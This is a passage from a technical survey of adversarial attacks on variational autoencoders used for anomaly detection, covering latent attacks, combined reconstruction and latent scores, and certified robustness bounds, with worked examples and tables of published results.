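| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 | 29 | 74 | 21 | 81 | 29 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 91 | 69 | 96 | 34 | 97 | 40 |

The latent attack is stronger than the output attack against the ordinary VAEs on digits and slightly weaker on portraits. It nearly fails against DRAW, but the output attack still makes considerable progress, so testing DRAW with the latent attack alone would make it look almost immune.

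*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) called the latent attack the most effective one known against VAEs. That was fair for simple models at the time, but GRILL has since outperformed latent attacks on two deeper autoencoders.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also found that no attack both reproduced the target well and kept the changes invisible. This is only mildly reassuring for detection, because an attacker who wants a low latent score needs only a code somewhere in the normal region, which is easier than reproducing one particular image. Visible changes also may not matter if no person looks at the input.

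### What a matched code does to each score

If the attack succeeds completely, the altered anomaly has exactly the same code as the target, and therefore the same latent score. A detector that uses only this score then classifies the anomaly as normal.

The decoder, however, now rebuilds the target. Let t̂ be the reconstruction of the target t. By the triangle inequality, the altered anomaly's reconstruction error is at least

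$$\lVert x+\delta-\hat{t}\rVert\ge\lVert x-t\rVert-\lVert\delta\rVert-\lVert t-\hat{t}\rVert$$

If the anomaly and the target are 10 apart, the change has length 1 and the target's reconstruction error is 0.5, then the changed anomaly's reconstruction error is at least 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5. A detector with a threshold of 2 would flag it.

The attack can even expose an anomaly that the detector would otherwise have missed. If the autoencoder originally reconstructed the anomaly with an error of 1.5, which is below the threshold, matching the target's latent code raises the error to at least 8.5.

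If the match is only approximate, the bound is weaker. Suppose the altered input's code is 0.1 away from the target's and the decoder can stretch distances by a factor of up to 20. The reconstruction can then be up to 2 away from t̂, and the guaranteed error falls from 8.5 to 6.5.

None of the three early demonstrations included anomaly scores. Kuzina and colleagues measured them in an attack on a hierarchical VAE and found that the altered images still scored as more anomalous than real ones.

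### Conflicting demands on the attacker

Denouden and colleagues add the latent score to the reconstruction error because the two scores fail on different inputs. In the diagonal example, only the latent score detects (100, 100) and only the reconstruction error detects (1, 0).

A detector that checks both makes evasion harder. The attacker needs a code in the normal region, and the image decoded from that code must also resemble the altered anomaly. If N is the set of codes that pass the latent check and τ is the threshold for reconstruction error, an attack can succeed only if

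$$\min_{z\in N}\lVert x-h(z)\rVert\le\tau+\lVert\delta\rVert$$

This follows from the triangle inequality again. To evade the detector, the decoded image h(z) must be within τ of the altered anomaly, which is ‖δ‖ from the original. For example, if the threshold is 2 and the change has length 1, some acceptable code must decode to an image within 3 of the original anomaly. If none does, no change of that size can evade the detector, however sensitive the encoder is.

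This condition does not depend on the encoder. If small input changes can move the code a long way, an attacker can reach the normal region with a small perturbation, but this doesn't help if every code there decodes to an image unlike the anomaly. The condition is hard for the defender to verify, because that requires finding the image closest to the anomaly that the decoder can produce from N, and a search that finds no close image may have missed one.

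The two demands do not always conflict. In the diagonal example, normal codes lie between −1.41 and 1.41, and the point (2, 1) has a code of 2.12 and a reconstruction error of 0.71. Moving the point to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the code to 1.41 and leaves the error unchanged, because the reconstruction moves by the same amount as the input. Moving it at right angles to the diagonal lowers the error without changing the code. The attacker can do both by moving the point to (1, 1), a distance of 1. The demands conflict when a small change to the input changes the code so much that the reconstruction moves much further than the input.

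### When the protection fails

The clearest case is an anomaly that closely resembles a normal input. If a scratched part and an intact one are only 1 apart, the triangle inequality no longer guarantees any reconstruction error after an attack of length 1. The attacker can therefore look for the easiest target. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses this approach against a classifier that compares internal representations. The target is the input from another class whose representation is closest. Many of the resulting images were ambiguous, so it was unclear whether the classifier had mislabelled them.

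The protection also fails if acceptable codes decode to anomalies. For example, if the latent score is the distance from a single mean, a blend of two digits like the one Bouman and Heskes found could pass both checks without any attack.

More generally, if blurry reconstructions give normal inputs large errors, the operator must raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms. Anomalies that the decoder reconstructs badly can then fall below the threshold.

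Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the detector combines its scores. Suppose an anomaly has a reconstruction score of 3 and a latent score of 9, both in standard deviations, and the detector flags totals above 8. An attack lowers the latent score to 1 but raises the reconstruction score to 6. The total falls from 12 to 7, so the anomaly passes. A separate threshold of 4 on each score would catch the anomaly before and after the attack, but it would also flag some normal inputs whose totals are below 8.

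### Tests of combined scores

Several detectors use both the code and the reconstruction. DAGMM, which *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) describes, joins the code to two measures of reconstruction error and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the result. The detector in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) combines reconstruction error with the code's likelihood under the prior. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to robustness to some anomalies in the training data, not to evasion.

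Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, tested a combination of latent-distance and reconstruction-error checks, though as a defence for image classifiers. Their VAE has a prior with one Gaussian for each class. The model rejects an input if the input's code is too far from the centre of the predicted class or if its reconstruction error is too high. If an attacker alters an image of a 2 so that its code falls in the region for 6s, the decoder produces a 6, and the reconstruction error should be high enough for the model to reject the image.

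Attacks on the encoder alone mostly failed. When Ghosh and colleagues attacked MNIST images with a single gradient step, at most 3.89% got through with the wrong label. The model rejected every image produced by PGD with default settings. These attacks ignored the decoder, so the results show only that the second check catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

The more relevant attack used full knowledge of the model and both thresholds. It minimised

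$$\left(\frac{\lVert x'-\hat{x}'\rVert^2}{\tau_{dec}}\right)^{a}+\left(\frac{d(x')}{\tau_{enc}}\right)^{b}+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

where x′ is the altered image, x̂′ its reconstruction and d(x′) the distance of its code from the centre of the target class. The exponents a and b are above 1, so the loss grows steeply once either score exceeds its threshold. Ghosh and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 house numbers, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The model either rejected or correctly classified every altered image.

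The result for house numbers is suspiciously good, so this may be weaker support for combining the scores than it appears. Without any attack, the model accepted 4.58% of the test images under the wrong label, so about 46 of 1,000 random images should already have been errors. If the sample included such images, the attack caused fewer errors than leaving the images unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues may have excluded them, but they do not mention doing so.

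The search was also limited because it started from the unaltered image and used one fixed weight for the size of the change, whereas Tabacof and colleagues tried a hundred weights for each pair. Repeating the search from random starting points and with different weights would have made the test much harder.

In an experiment closer to anomaly detection, Ghosh and colleagues started from images of random noise and tried to make the model accept them as members of a class. Most of the resulting images got past the encoder, but the model rejected them because their reconstruction errors were very high. The few it accepted had come to look like genuine images of the target class. The condition on decoded images predicts this, but noise is an easy anomaly to detect. An image of a slightly defective product starts much closer to the images that the decoder can produce.

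The experiments also confirmed that blurry reconstructions weaken the detector. The main model kept the spread of every code fixed. When Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder set the spread, as in an ordinary VAE, the reconstructions became blurrier and the reconstruction threshold rose. The model then rejected few of the images altered by the single-step attack, and it made more errors as the alterations grew larger. A combined detector can therefore lose much of its protection when its latent space is regularised differently, even though it still performs both checks.

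Attacks on related defences are another reason for caution. MagNet rejects inputs that its autoencoders reconstruct badly and corrects the rest before classification, but it does not check whether their latent codes are normal. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) shows that changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier can defeat MagNet. Ghosh and colleagues argue that their additional latent check fixes this weakness.

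But one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented did include latent terms. This generative classifier combined the reconstruction loss, the label loss and the code's probabilities under the prior and the encoder, and also rejected inputs with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues chose it partly because its complexity made it hard to evaluate, and they recommend simple attacks on the most important parts of such a defence. For an anomaly detector that combines reconstruction and latent terms, that could mean first searching the normal codes for the one whose decoded image is closest to the anomaly, and then altering the anomaly towards that image.

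## Why a smoother latent space should be harder to attack

A latent attack works when a small change to the input moves the code a long way and the decoder turns the new code into something different. Gaps in the latent space make this easier. The decoder trains only on codes that the encoder produces, so a code in an empty region can decode to almost anything. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, trace these gaps to a conflict in the VAE objective. Matching the prior requires codes that together fill a whole Gaussian, while reconstruction works better with narrow, well-separated ones. The compromise leaves parts of the prior empty, and an attacker can push a code into one of them.

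Noise in the encoder should help close the gaps, because it trains the decoder on a cloud of codes around each mean. Burgess and colleagues explained that where these clouds overlap, training gives similar inputs nearby codes. A small move in the latent space should therefore change the reconstruction only a little.

How much this helps depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise. Suppose an attack shifts a one-number code by 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the distributions of noisy codes before and after the attack barely overlap. With noise of 0.1 they share 62% of their probability, and with noise of 0.2 they share 80%, so the decoder mostly receives codes that it could have received without the attack.

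### A margin around each input

The definition of r-robustness needs some care for a VAE, because the reconstruction varies from draw to draw even without an attack. Camuto and colleagues use the reconstruction of the mean code as the reference. They first require that more than half of the random reconstructions of the unaltered input fall within a distance r of this reference. The margin R is then the size of input change below which this remains true, whatever the direction of the change. They prove that, for small changes,

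$$R\;\ge\;\frac{\left(\min_i\sigma_i\right)\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\lVert J\rVert_F}$$

Here σ_i is the noise in dimension i of the code, and p is the probability that a reconstruction of the unaltered input falls within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. J is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each mean changes with each pixel, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

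The proof starts from the worst possible decoder, where a flat boundary in the latent space separates acceptable reconstructions from unacceptable ones and is perpendicular to the direction with the least noise. If a share p of the draws falls on the acceptable side, the mean is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. An attack that moves the mean onto the boundary makes exactly half of the draws unacceptable. An input change of length ‖δ‖ moves the mean by at most about ‖J‖‖δ‖, so dividing the mean's distance from the boundary by ‖J‖ gives the margin.

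With noise of 0.1, a probability of 0.9 and a Jacobian norm of 2, the margin is at least 0.1 × 1.28 / 2 = 0.064. Doubling the noise and halving the norm raises this lower bound to 0.256, if the probability stays at 0.9.

The least noisy dimension sets the bound, so a single very precise number in the code can make it too loose to be useful. The bound is also conservative because it uses the Frobenius norm, which for a code of 20 numbers can be up to √20, or about 4.5, times the largest factor by which the encoder stretches a change. But the bound can also be too optimistic, because it relies on a linear approximation of the encoder, which is exact for a ReLU network only until some unit switches on or off.

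Camuto and colleagues also assume that the attack changes the mean of the code but not its noise. They tested this on 25 images for each of several VAEs, and most of the damage came through the mean. In another test with five networks and 25 inputs, the margins they estimated by attacking the model rose almost linearly with the bound.

### When noise stops helping

More noise also scatters the reconstructions of unaltered inputs, which lowers p. If doubling the noise in the example cut p from 0.9 to 0.6, the margin would fall from 0.064 to 0.051 despite the smaller Jacobian. At p = 0.5 the margin is zero, and below that the model is not r-robust even without an attack.

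This can happen quickly in a simple case with a one-dimensional code, an encoder with a Jacobian norm of 1, and a fixed linear decoder whose reconstructions stay within r as long as the code stays within 0.2 of its mean.

| Encoder noise | Probability p | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.954 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.683 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.495 | none |

For this decoder, adding noise only weakens the guarantee. The benefit of noise must therefore come mostly from training, where it forces the decoder to become smoother. We should not expect the same effect from adding noise to a finished model.

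The experiments of Camuto and colleagues fit this reading, because they added the noise during training. They trained VAEs on MNIST with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation, and the estimated margin for r = 4 grew with the added noise. They also tried directly penalising the Jacobian, the other half of the formula, but this made the models worse at generating images.

Noise also raises the smallest r for which any guarantee is possible. Camuto and colleagues say that r must exceed √2 times the root-mean-square distance between the reconstructions and the reference, but their proof, which uses Markov's inequality, shows only that such an r is sufficient. In the linear example, 0.67 times that distance is enough.

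### What β changes in the bound

Camuto and colleagues prove that, for a given decoder, the best encoder distribution for a β-VAE is

$$q(z|x)\;\propto\;p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

A larger β gives less weight to the evidence from the input, so the distribution moves towards the prior. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the evidence alone would fix a code to within 0.1. With β = 1, the noise is 0.10 and the mean is 99% of its value under the evidence alone. With β = 10, the noise rises to 0.30 and the mean falls to 91% of that value, and with β = 100 they are 0.71 and 50%. The mean responds less to the input as β grows, which shrinks the Jacobian, but most of the improvement in this example comes from the added noise.

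In experiments on MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 1 and 10 increased the noise, shrank the Jacobian and increased the estimated margins across the whole dataset. Very high values of β ruin the reconstructions, so no margin exists for a reasonable r.

A small encoder Jacobian is weak evidence of robustness by itself. If a model multiplied every code by 10 and its decoder first divided by 10, the reconstructions would stay the same. The encoder's Lipschitz constant would be ten times as large and the decoder's a tenth as large. The noise would also be ten times as large, so the ratio of noise to Jacobian, and therefore the margin, would not change. A VAE's prior discourages such rescaling by fixing a preferred scale for the codes, but a plain autoencoder has no such constraint. Comparing the encoder constants of two autoencoders can therefore be meaningless unless the comparison also includes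 their decoders and noise.

### Building the guarantee into the network

The bound of Camuto and colleagues applies to one input at a time and can only be calculated after training. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) wanted to choose the level of robustness in advance, so they limited the Lipschitz constant of the decoder to a and that of the encoder's mean to b. In the simplest version, they also fixed the noise σ for all inputs.

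They compare a random reconstruction of the altered input with an independent random reconstruction of the original. The squared distance between the two codes averages at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖², where ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of noise levels. (The noise actually contributes 2‖σ‖², so this gives some of the guarantee away.) The decoder stretches the distance by at most a, and Markov's inequality turns the average into a probability. The reconstructions stay within r of each other with probability at least q if

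$$\lVert\delta\rVert\;\le\;\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-q)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2-4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}$$

They derive a second margin from a sharper limit on unusually large noise, and use whichever of the two is larger.

With a = b = 5, r = 8, q = 0.5 and a noise length of 0.1, the guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.22. Raising both constants to 10 reduces this to 0.05. More noise also reduces it, whereas noise appears to help in the formula of Camuto and colleagues. That formula holds p fixed as the noise varies, while this one holds the decoder's constant fixed, as in the table above. (For noise that depends on the input, the published formula for the margin omits a square on the noise length. This understates the guarantee when the length is below 1 and overstates it above 1.)

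To enforce the limits, Barrett and colleagues keep the weight matrix of every layer orthonormal, so that it cannot stretch any distance, and then scale the layer's output. In a three-layer network with a limit of 8, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2. They replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values instead of setting some to zero. A Lipschitz-limited network can represent fewer functions with ReLUs than with GroupSort.

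They tested these Lipschitz-VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with codes of ten numbers. The margins they estimated by attack were always larger than the guaranteed ones, as they should be, and often much larger. On MNIST, the Lipschitz-VAEs also had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE. Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were the most useful. Below that range the reconstructions were too poor, and above it the models were about as robust as a standard VAE. Within the range, models with better reconstruction had smaller margins.

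A weak attack overestimates a model's robustness, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues showed that vanishing gradients can make a VAE look more robust than it is. This probably doesn't undermine the comparison here, because networks with orthonormal layers and GroupSort largely preserve the size of gradients. Gradients should therefore guide the attack at least as well on the Lipschitz-VAEs as on the standard VAE.

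A standard VAE kept its codes close to the prior, but the Lipschitz-VAEs spread theirs far beyond it, leaving less overlap between the codes of different inputs. Some spreading is unavoidable when the decoder has a small Lipschitz constant. To reproduce two images that are a distance of 10 apart, a decoder with a constant of 5 needs codes at least 2 apart, and one with a constant of 1 needs codes at least 10 apart. Limiting the Lipschitz constant can therefore reduce the overlap that the smoothness argument depends on. Barrett and colleagues found that raising β brought the codes back towards the prior, so the two kinds of regularisation may work better together.

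*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for fixed noise and Lipschitz limits. Its method, CIVET, calculates the range of means and noise levels that any permitted change to the input could produce. It then finds a box in the latent space that contains most of the probability for each resulting distribution, and trains the network to keep the decoder's worst error over that box low. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error, and the certified figures hold for at least 95% of random draws.

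| Dataset and pixel limit | Lipschitz-VAE, no attack | CIVET, no attack | Lipschitz-VAE, certified | CIVET, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0038 | 0.0253 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112 | 0.0062 | 0.0267 | 0.0153 |

CIVET is clearly better on CIFAR-10, although Barrett and colleagues had designed their networks for simpler images. It also took longer to train, needing 296 minutes for the larger limit on CIFAR-10, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz-VAE.

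### The most damaging direction

A single Lipschitz constant covers every input and every direction, but an attacker only needs the worst direction at one input. Khan and Storkey calculate it from the encoder's pullback metric, a matrix that measures how far a small step in the input moves the code. If J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the noise, the matrix is

$$G=J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma$$

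and a step η moves the code by an average squared distance of ηᵀGη. For a step of fixed length, this is largest along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 0.25, a step of length 0.1 moves the code by 0.3 in the first direction and by 0.05 in the second. The linear attack of Kuzina and colleagues uses the same idea but leaves out the noise term.

A single step in this direction severely changed the reconstructions of digits, clothing and celebrity portraits, while the inputs looked almost unchanged. The result is exact only for very small steps, so an attacker who can change the input more may do better by taking several steps and recalculating the gradient at each one.

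Khan and Storkey then trained VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and it took larger steps to damage the reconstructions. This agrees with the analysis of Camuto and colleagues, but two details weaken the evidence. First, the eigenvalue depends on the scale of the codes. Halving every code divides it by four without changing any reconstruction, although a version of the metric that includes the decoder avoids this. Second, Khan and Storkey define the attack as a step size times the eigenvalue times the eigenvector. If they used that formula as written, models with low β received larger changes at the same nominal step size, which would exaggerate their weakness.

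They also conclude from a fall in the entropy of the eigenvalues that a higher β makes the encoder respond more evenly in all directions. But entropy is highest when the eigenvalues are equal, at least once they are scaled to sum to 1, so a fall does not support this.

Since a high β blurs reconstructions, Khan and Storkey propose mixup as an alternative. It blends two training images x_i and x_j, and blends their codes in the same proportion:

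$$x_m=\alpha x_i+(1-\alpha)x_j,\qquad z_m=\alpha z_i+(1-\alpha)z_j$$

An added penalty trains the encoder to map x_m to z_m and the decoder to map z_m to x_m. This gives the decoder a training target in latent regions that might otherwise stay empty. Mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue on both datasets, and the example reconstructions stayed fairly sharp. Khan and Storkey warn that mixup may not fill every gap.

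Mixup, however, trains the network to reconstruct images such as a blend of a 4 and a 7, which is not a normal digit. The smoother model may resist attacks on its reconstructions but still be worse at recognising anomalies.

### From a stable reconstruction to a stable verdict

These guarantees limit how far a reconstruction can move, but a detector scores an input by its distance from its reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, an attack that moves the input by at most ε and the reconstruction by at most r changes this score by at most ε + r. An anomaly is therefore guaranteed to stay flagged, and a normal input to stay unflagged, only if its original score is more than ε + r from the threshold. With a threshold of 2, ε = 0.5 and r = 1, the guarantee covers anomalies that score above 3.5 and normal inputs that score below 0.5.

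Regularisation can reduce r but not ε. In the one-step attack on the linear autoencoder, r was zero, but the score still fell by 0.14, which is exactly how far the input moved.

For Barrett and colleagues' certificates, r is the larger problem. The next table uses their formula with both constants set to 5, a noise length of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5. The second column shows the value per pixel when r is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

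| Allowed movement r | Movement per pixel | Certified input change | Amount by which an anomaly must clear the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 8.22 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.04 | none | no guarantee |

In their experiments, Barrett and colleagues used r = 8, which corresponds to a change of 0.29 in every pixel. That may be enough to turn one digit into another, so this certificate is of very little use to a detector, even though the attack it covers averages only about two brightness levels per pixel. A smaller r makes the requirement on the anomaly more realistic, but the size of the certified attack soon shrinks to zero.

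If the detector decodes one random draw and the guarantee holds with a probability of only a little over 50%, an altered anomaly could pass almost half the time. An attacker who could submit it ten times would then almost certainly succeed at least once. Requiring a probability of 95% reduces the certified change for r = 8 from 0.22 to 0.15.

A detector can avoid this randomness by always decoding the mean code. The reconstruction then moves by at most abε, and the score changes by at most (1 + ab)ε. If both constants are 5, that limit is 26ε, so an anomaly that scores 1 above the threshold will still be detected after any change shorter than 0.038. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes the same principle for classifiers, where the gap between the top two class scores determines how much the input can change without changing the prediction.

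CIVET's certificates mainly help against false alarms. They bound the distance between the reconstruction and the original image, but the detector compares the reconstruction with the altered image, so the bound must be increased to allow for the alteration. For CIFAR-10 with alterations of up to 2/255, this raises the average certified error from 0.0055 to 0.0067, not far above the 0.0049 without an attack. With alterations of up to 8/255, it rises from 0.0153 to 0.0241, almost four times the error on unaltered images. An operator who set the threshold that high to avoid false alarms would miss every anomaly with a lower error.

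### Certifying the anomaly score

The factor of 26 arises because the guarantee has to cover an encoder and a decoder as well as the score. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) drop the autoencoder and train a network to output the score directly. The score estimates the distance to the edge of the normal data, positive on one side and negative on the other. Because the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, a change of length ε to the input alters the score by at most ε.

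A network that gave every input the same score would also satisfy this limit, but it would fail the training task. Béthune and colleagues generate artificial anomalies, move them towards the current estimate of the edge, and train the network to separate them from normal data. This objective rewards the network for scoring normal and anomalous inputs differently, whereas limiting an autoencoder's latent space does not.

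The limit also gives a certified AUROC with almost no extra computation. In the earlier example, normal scores of 1, 2 and 4 and anomaly scores of 3, 6 and 7 gave an AUROC of 0.89. If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.75, the normal scores rise at worst to 1.75, 2.75 and 4.75, and the anomaly scores fall to 2.25, 5.25 and 6.25. The anomaly still has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC cannot fall below 0.78. With the autoencoder's factor of 26, the same guarantee would cover only changes of up to 0.029.

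Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, keep the reconstruction error but use smoothness to give it a lower bound. Their autoencoder describes each record by how well it fits a set of learned boxes, each of which gives a range for every feature. If a record lies far beyond all the boxes in every feature that they restrict, its code is nearly equal to a fixed code c₀, whatever the record contains. With a Lipschitz-limited decoder g, the reconstruction must then be close to g(c₀), so the error is at least the record's distance from g(c₀), minus a small allowance. Altering the record does not help the attacker unless it moves at least one of those features back towards the boxes.

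This guarantee does not cover the more common anomalies, in which only a few features are unusual. The detector's main accuracy results also come from a version without the Lipschitz limit. Diop and Plantevit also rescale each feature to between −1 and 1 and clip test values to that range. Clipping can hide anomalies, although they consider this unlikely. For example, if the normal data lie on the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), the anomaly (100, 100) becomes the normal point (1, 1) before it reaches the network.

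## Experiments on variational autoencoders with stronger regularisation

In theory, stronger regularisation should make a VAE harder to attack, at least until its codes lose too much information. In experiments, Willetts and colleagues found a large benefit, Kuzina and colleagues found that attacks still worked, and Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, found slight harm. All three studies measured how far attacks move codes and reconstructions, but not how attacks affect detection accuracy, so their results apply to anomaly detectors only indirectly.

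### Penalising dependence within the code

Willetts and colleagues wanted the smoothness that a high β brings without the blurred reconstructions. They therefore increased only one part of the penalty, the total correlation, which measures how strongly the numbers in a code depend on each other:

$$TC=D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(z_j) is the distribution of the j-th number in the code. The ordinary VAE penalty already contains this term. A β-TCVAE multiplies it by β and leaves the rest unchanged, so β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

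Suppose half of the codes lie near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1). Each coordinate is then near 1 half of the time and near −1 otherwise, so independent coordinates would also produce codes near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those corners are empty, and the total correlation is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If training moves codes into them until all four corners are equally full, the total correlation falls to zero. The penalty therefore closes some of the gaps an attacker could use, but leaves the space around the centre empty.

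The penalty also lets the encoder use more noise. When Willetts and colleagues trained on celebrity portraits with β = 10, the noise levelled off in an ordinary β-VAE but went higher in the β-TCVAE.

They ran the latent attack on models of three image collections: simple shapes, chairs and 3D faces. For each model, they attacked 20 images with 50 values of λ (the weight on the size of the change), ranging from about a millionth to about a million. They recorded the attacker's final loss, which is high when the altered image's code is still far from the target's.

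On all three datasets, the loss was much higher with β above 1 than with β = 1. In many cases, it fell again when β became too large, which Willetts and colleagues link to the weaker pressure to reconstruct well. In the extreme case, all images would have the same code distribution, and the attacker would match the target without changing anything.

However, the attacker's loss is an imperfect measure of robustness. When λ is a million, the penalty for almost any change outweighs the benefit, so the attacker leaves the image alone and the loss is the original divergence between the two codes. If the averages include all 50 values of λ, as the description suggests, they partly measure how far apart the model places different images before any attack.

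Willetts and colleagues checked whether blurred reconstructions could explain the result. Under the latent attack, the distance from the target grew faster with β than the ordinary reconstruction error did, so blur did not fully explain it. The pattern was much less clear when they attacked the output. They also found no simple relation between robustness and a score for disentanglement, which is the degree to which each number in the code describes a single feature of the image.

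### The Seatbelt-VAE

The total-correlation penalty still made reconstructions worse, but less than a high β did. Willetts and colleagues therefore turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes and usually reconstruct better. The encoder computes a first code z¹ from the image, then z² from z¹ and the image, and so on up to the top layer.

In the simplest design, the decoder works down the same chain and produces the image from z¹ alone. Adding the penalty to this model did not bring the expected robustness. Willetts and colleagues suspect that an attacker only has to control z¹, whatever happens in the layers above.

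In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives all the layers at once, and the extra penalty applies to the top layer z^L:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Seatbelt}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}-(\beta-1)\,D_{KL}\Big(q(z^L)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z^L_j)\Big)$$

The attack was therefore changed to aim for the target's codes in every layer, which generally worked slightly better than attacking only the top or bottom layer.

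At the highest β, the attacker's loss on the Seatbelt-VAE was about ten million times as high as at the lowest, for both chairs and faces. This ratio overstates the change, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the code means, relative to the noise. Even so, that distance would have to grow about 3,200-fold to explain the increase on its own. Some code distributions must have become very narrow or moved very far apart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regularisation protects a model by making them overlap. The penalty acts only on the top layer, so the lower layers may be responsible.

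A second measure, the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, only doubled. It depends on the decoder's output and is probably more informative. The Seatbelt-VAE still does better on it, and also beat the β-TCVAE under all three attacks that Willetts and colleagues tried.

The plain VAE turned the attacked portrait into something close to the target person. The β-TCVAE produced a face that resembled neither the target nor the original, and only the Seatbelt-VAE still produced the original person. The attacker failed against both regularised models, since neither produced the target. But a detector that compares input and reconstruction could still raise a false alarm on the β-TCVAE's output, because the reconstructed face does not resemble the original.

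Willetts and colleagues trained a classifier on the codes and then attacked the encoder, with targets from other classes and λ = 1. This was the closest they came to testing a decision. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Dataset and test | Plain VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, no attack | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| House numbers, attacked | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
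| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Both regularised models clearly did better under attack, although they were less accurate on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. This is encouraging for latent scores, which, like the classifier, depend only on the code. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of every class, whereas an anomaly detector has to score inputs unlike any in its training data.

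### Steadier codes and the same wrong reconstructions

In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues trained VAEs with several values of β, up to 10, on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Here β multiplied the whole penalty. They combined 50 original images with 10 targets and, for each pair, searched for a change to the original, of length at most 1, that would give it the target's code.

With higher β, the encoder was more robust as measured by the symmetric KL divergence between the code distributions before and after the attack, which was smaller. But the reconstructions of the altered images still resembled the targets more than the originals, and the attacker did not need larger changes to the input. An untargeted attack also still worked at high β.

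The two findings are compatible because regularisation changes the scale on which the divergence measures distance. Suppose the original has a code mean of 0, the target has a mean of 1, and the attack reaches the target exactly. The divergence between the original and attacked codes is 50 nats if the noise is 0.1, but only about 1 nat if the noise is 0.7. In both cases the attack succeeds completely and the decoder produces the target.

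In the trained models, the average divergence between an image's code distribution and the prior fell from 15.1 to 3.9 nats as β rose from 1 to 10. As the distributions moved closer to the prior, they generally moved closer to each other.

The same effect complicates any comparison with Willetts and colleagues. They measured the divergence between the attacked code and the target, where a larger value means more robustness, while Kuzina and colleagues measured the attacked code's divergence from the original, where a smaller value does. Bringing all codes closer together therefore makes a model look worse by the first measure and better by the second, even if the attacker can do as much as before.

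### Comparing the reconstructions directly

Two studies from 2022 avoid this problem by comparing the decoder's output images before and after an attack. Both measure how alike the images look using multi-scale structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, used 50 steps of PGD to move each latent code as far as possible. For each regularised model, they trained versions with β = 2, 5 and 10 and reported the most robust. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, used an attack that directly maximises the change in the reconstruction. The table shows the similarity after fairly large changes to the input. The first study let each pixel change by up to 0.2, which allows a total length of 5.6 for the change to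 a 28 × 28 image, and the second limited this length to 5.

| Study | Dataset | Plain VAE | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzina and colleagues | MNIST | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Kuzina and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Kuzina and colleagues | Coloured MNIST | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Saseendran and colleagues | MNIST | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Saseendran and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
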